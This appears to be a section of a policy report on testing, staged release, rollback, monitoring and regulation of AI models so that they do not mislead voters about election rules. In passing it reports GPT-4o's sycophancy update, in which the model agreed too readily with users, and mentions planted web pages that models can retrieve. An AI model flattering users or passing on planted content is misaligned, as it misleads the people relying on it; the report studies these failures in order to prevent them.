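For voting rules, the operator could write a fixed set of questions with known answers. Ten rules in each of 50 states, with three versions of each question (one neutral, one containing a wrong date and one in Spanish), make 1,500 questions. The operator can run them all automatically before any user sees a new version of the assistant. A wrong answer about a registration deadline should block the release, or at least make the assistant show the official answer instead.

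The fixed set of tests finds only the faults that the people who wrote it thought of. OpenAI had many automated tests and still missed sycophancy. The operator therefore also needs to look at answers to real questions, which requires giving the new version to some users.

### Staged release and the number of answers to grade

In a staged release, the operator gives a changed model to a small random share of users and widens access only if checks pass. Suppose the old version misleads in 1% of answers and the new one in 2%. To compare them, the operator grades n answers from each, where

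**n = [1.645 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real rise. With rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 1,800.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI. The table assumes that each user asks one question a week and that one question in 200 is about voting.

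| Share of users with the new version | People reached in a week | Extra misleading answers in a week | Time to collect 1,800 answers | Time to collect 1,800 answers about voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 5,000 | 36 minutes | 5 days |
| 1% | 5 million | 50,000 | 4 minutes | 12 hours |
| 100% | 500 million | 5 million | 2 seconds | 7 minutes |

A full release would save the operator about half a day in collecting answers about voting, but would expose a hundred times as many people. Most users ask more than one question a week, so the real times would be shorter. Grading the answers would probably take longer than collecting them.

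Grading errors make the comparison much harder. The grading model in the earlier example, which catches 90% of misleading answers but also flags 5% of sound ones, would flag 5.9% of one version's answers and 6.7% of the other's. The operator would need about 10,000 answers from each version to tell them apart. If people check every flagged answer and remove the false alarms, about 2,000 from each version are enough, and people would have to read only 120 to 140 answers per version.

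A rise of one percentage point in the overall error rate can hide a serious local fault. About 3% of Americans live in Michigan. If a third of their voting questions concern the registration deadline, and a new version gets that deadline wrong every time, the national error rate rises by about one point. Graders would need thousands of randomly sampled answers to detect that rise, while a single question in the fixed set would reveal the fault. An operator needs both methods, since the fixed set cannot find a fault nobody expected.

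A staged release works only if the operator measures accuracy. OpenAI's small trial rightly exposed few people, but a longer trial with the same measure would probably have been just as reassuring. Staging also doesn't protect against faults that arise outside the company, such as a planted web page that every version of the model can find.

### When to roll back

With a rollback rule, the operator decides in advance what result will make it restore the old version and who can order that. OpenAI spent two days watching early use before acting. Some of that delay was probably unavoidable, but a rule that the engineer on duty could apply at a weekend would shorten the delay.

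Under one simple rule, the operator grades 800 answers a day and raises an alarm if 13 or more are misleading. If the usual error rate is 1%, the operator expects 8. The chance of an alarm is then about 6% on an ordinary day and 81% if the error rate has doubled. A single alarm would be too weak a reason to roll back, because about 22 a year would be false. The operator could grade another 800 answers after an alarm and roll back only if 13 or more of those are also misleading. This would cut false rollbacks to between one and two a year, but would confirm a real doubling on the same day only about two-thirds of the time.

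Restoring an old version can bring back old mistakes. A model from before a change in the law might give the previous deadline, so the operator should run the fixed questions on the old version too. The operator could also postpone every optional change in the last two weeks before an election, when a fault would reach the most voters and leave the least time for correction.

### Changes to the system prompt

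The Grok incidents showed that a system-prompt edit can do a lot of damage, yet operators can easily treat one as too small to test because it is only a few lines of text. Editing the prompt is also useful in an emergency because it is fast. OpenAI made its Sunday-night edit long before it finished restoring the old model.

A second person should therefore review each edit, and the operator should run the fixed questions and release the edit in stages, as with a new model. Emergency edits could go out at once and receive the same review the next day.

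Publishing each change with its date would help outside auditors connect a sudden rise in errors to its cause. An operator concerned that publishing a prompt would make its safeguards easier to evade could withhold those lines and still publish the date and purpose of the edit. Publication would not prevent faults, however. Grok's second incident came after xAI had promised to publish its prompts.

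### Monitoring after release

An assistant's answers can get worse even if the operator changes nothing, for example when a deadline passes, a court changes a rule, or a false story appears in search results. The operator should repeat the fixed questions every day during an election and update the reference answers whenever a rule changes.

Outside auditors also learn more by repeating their tests. Erikson describes two studies of chatbots' voting advice by the Dutch data protection authority. In the first, done before the October 2025 parliamentary election, the chatbots greatly over-recommended two of 15 parties. In the second, on the March 2026 municipal elections, they recommended local parties much less often than national ones, a fault that a test of national politics could not have shown.

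Conversation logs are the best record of what users ask, but they contain private information. An operator can learn a lot from them without letting staff read them. For example, software could find answers that give a registration deadline, extract only the state and the date, and compare them with the official list. It could delete everything else and report only totals for groups of at least 50 people, though these totals would leave out faults affecting a very small local contest. For subjects without a list of right answers, such as rumours, someone would still have to read some conversations, preferably from users who had agreed to it and with names removed.

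User reports are useful mainly when acting on a wrong answer exposes the mistake, as when a voter finds an online form closed. County election offices would probably notice a widespread error sooner, because they hear from many voters with the same mistaken idea. Operators could give these offices a direct contact and promise a reply within hours.

### Why incident databases miss false beliefs

Public incident databases rely mostly on news stories. Mengesha and colleagues describe two of the largest, the AI Incident Database, with 1,460 incidents, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with 9,218. An assistant's mistake enters such a database only if someone notices it, traces it to the assistant and reports it, the database picks up the report, and the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

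Even if the chances at each step look generous, very few cases would end up in a database. Suppose that 10% of misled voters discover the mistake, 30% of those blame the assistant, 20% of those keep a record, and 5% of those reach someone who reports it. If a database picks up a tenth of these reports and half of those fit its definition, it would include about 13 of the 880,000 misled voters in the central estimate.

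The self-harm case shows a similar gap with real data. After removing duplicates and general stories, Mengesha and colleagues counted four people in the OECD monitor for 2025, while they estimated about 4 million harmful conversations. The two figures measure different things, since most of those conversations did not end in a death or injury that a newspaper would report, but nobody could have guessed the number of conversations from the number of people in the monitor.

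Counts can also jump for reasons unrelated to harm. In the AI Incident Database, the count for self-harm rose from two in 2024 to between about 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised wider problems, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its users. The OECD's software can split one event into several if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

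The databases are still useful for learning how failures happen, and they may catch a fault dramatic enough for journalists to notice. For private and widespread harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies instead.

### Telling the people affected

Fixing an assistant does not correct the beliefs of people who have already read its wrong answers. OpenAI told the public about the GPT-4o fault in two posts, but neither describes a message to the users who had talked to the faulty model.

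A notice could help a lot with a wrong deadline. In the earlier example of a fault lasting one busy day, 270,000 people get a wrong rule and 135,000 believe it. Suppose the operator can identify 80% of them from its logs, half of those read the notice in time, and 90% of the readers accept the correction. About 49,000 people would stop believing the wrong rule. The benefit depends heavily on speed, because a notice that arrives after the deadline corrects the belief too late for people to register.

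The operator doesn't need to identify perfectly who received the wrong deadline. If the notice gives the correct deadline and links to the state's website, someone who receives it by mistake loses only a few seconds. The notice should appear in the original conversation, because an email could reveal to others what the person had asked about. People who read a search summary or used the assistant without an account may be impossible to reach individually, so the operator should also tell election offices and publish the correction.

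Companies have reasons to avoid sending correction notices. A company that sends one admits a mistake and might face lawsuits, and the notice could look like interference if it reaches voters days before an election. Copying the election office's wording would reduce the last risk. People would also learn to ignore notices if they often received them about trivial errors, so operators should reserve them for mistakes that could harm someone.

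Sycophancy is harder to correct because each user was told something different. OpenAI could have marked every conversation from the days the GPT-4o update was live with a warning that the model had agreed too readily. A user who had stopped seeing a friend on the model's advice might then have reconsidered. A general warning would probably do less than a specific correction, such as the rebuttals that reduced conspiracy beliefs in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

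### European law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice or by other methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Companies that follow the Code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. That could cover a model built to push a view. It probably doesn't cover an unintended error about a deadline, since manipulation suggests an attempt to influence people. Another obstacle is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older, weaker models also give outdated deadlines.

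Companies must also report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
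| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A fault that caused many people to lose their vote might count as a breach of fundamental rights, though this is debatable. Even if it did, a company that discovered the fault a week before an election could wait until afterwards to report it. The report would go to regulators, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the law doesn't require them to publish it. A false belief that caused no serious harm would not have to be reported.

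The Code requires companies to investigate causes and to include related near misses in their reports. They must also check research papers, social media and incident databases for signs of problems, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them. An operator could apply the same process to errors about voting without being legally required to.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, fits mass misinformation better. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections. The law applies even when nobody intends harm, so a common-cause failure that gave voters the wrong election date would be relevant.

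ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated a "very large online search engine" in the EU. Its search function had about 159.1 million monthly users there, more than three times the 45 million threshold for designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. An outside auditor must examine the service every year, and fines for breaking the rules can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue.

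It is less clear whether the DSA covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The Commission can examine such systems where applicable, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. If the chat function does not count as a related system, the law would cover an answer based on a current web page but perhaps not one from the model's memory, which is more likely to be out of date.

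The designation could also improve the estimates of exposure and error. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study risks in the EU, and other researchers can collect publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could make a similar request for data on how often people in one country ask ChatGPT about voting rules and how often it searches before answering.

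### Gaps in American law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a few developers of advanced models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these laws require reports only of catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and do not require the reports to be published. A company whose assistant gave 100,000 voters the wrong deadline would not have to report the error under either law. As of May 2026, only the EU and these two states had laws requiring reports of AI incidents.

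In March 2026 Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice. Erikson considers the ban too broad because such advice can help people who find party programmes hard to use. She prefers independent audits of companies' election policies, with public funding or data access for universities and civil society groups. Audits also seem better than a ban for answers about voting rules, since a ban would remove correct answers too. They would work best if they continued after release, because a yearly audit could miss a fault that lasted a week.

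### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

The largest AI companies publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They have disagreed about whether to include persuasion among these abilities.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, nine days before the GPT-4o rollout began. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks only risks that meet criteria such as being measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

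Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, on a scale that causes severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no specific commitment, because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

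Companies revise these documents often, so an analyst should check the current versions. The main disagreement is over whether persuasion can be measured well enough, and could do enough damage, to justify holding back a model. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that researchers can measure how far a model shifts opinions, but don't settle how much damage those shifts would do.

Neither approach would address most of the midterm errors. A threshold for manipulation concerns a model's power to influence people, but a model needs no persuasive skill to mislead them with an outdated deadline. OpenAI's promise to let hallucination and unreliability block a launch is more relevant, if the company sets a maximum error rate and lets outsiders check the result.
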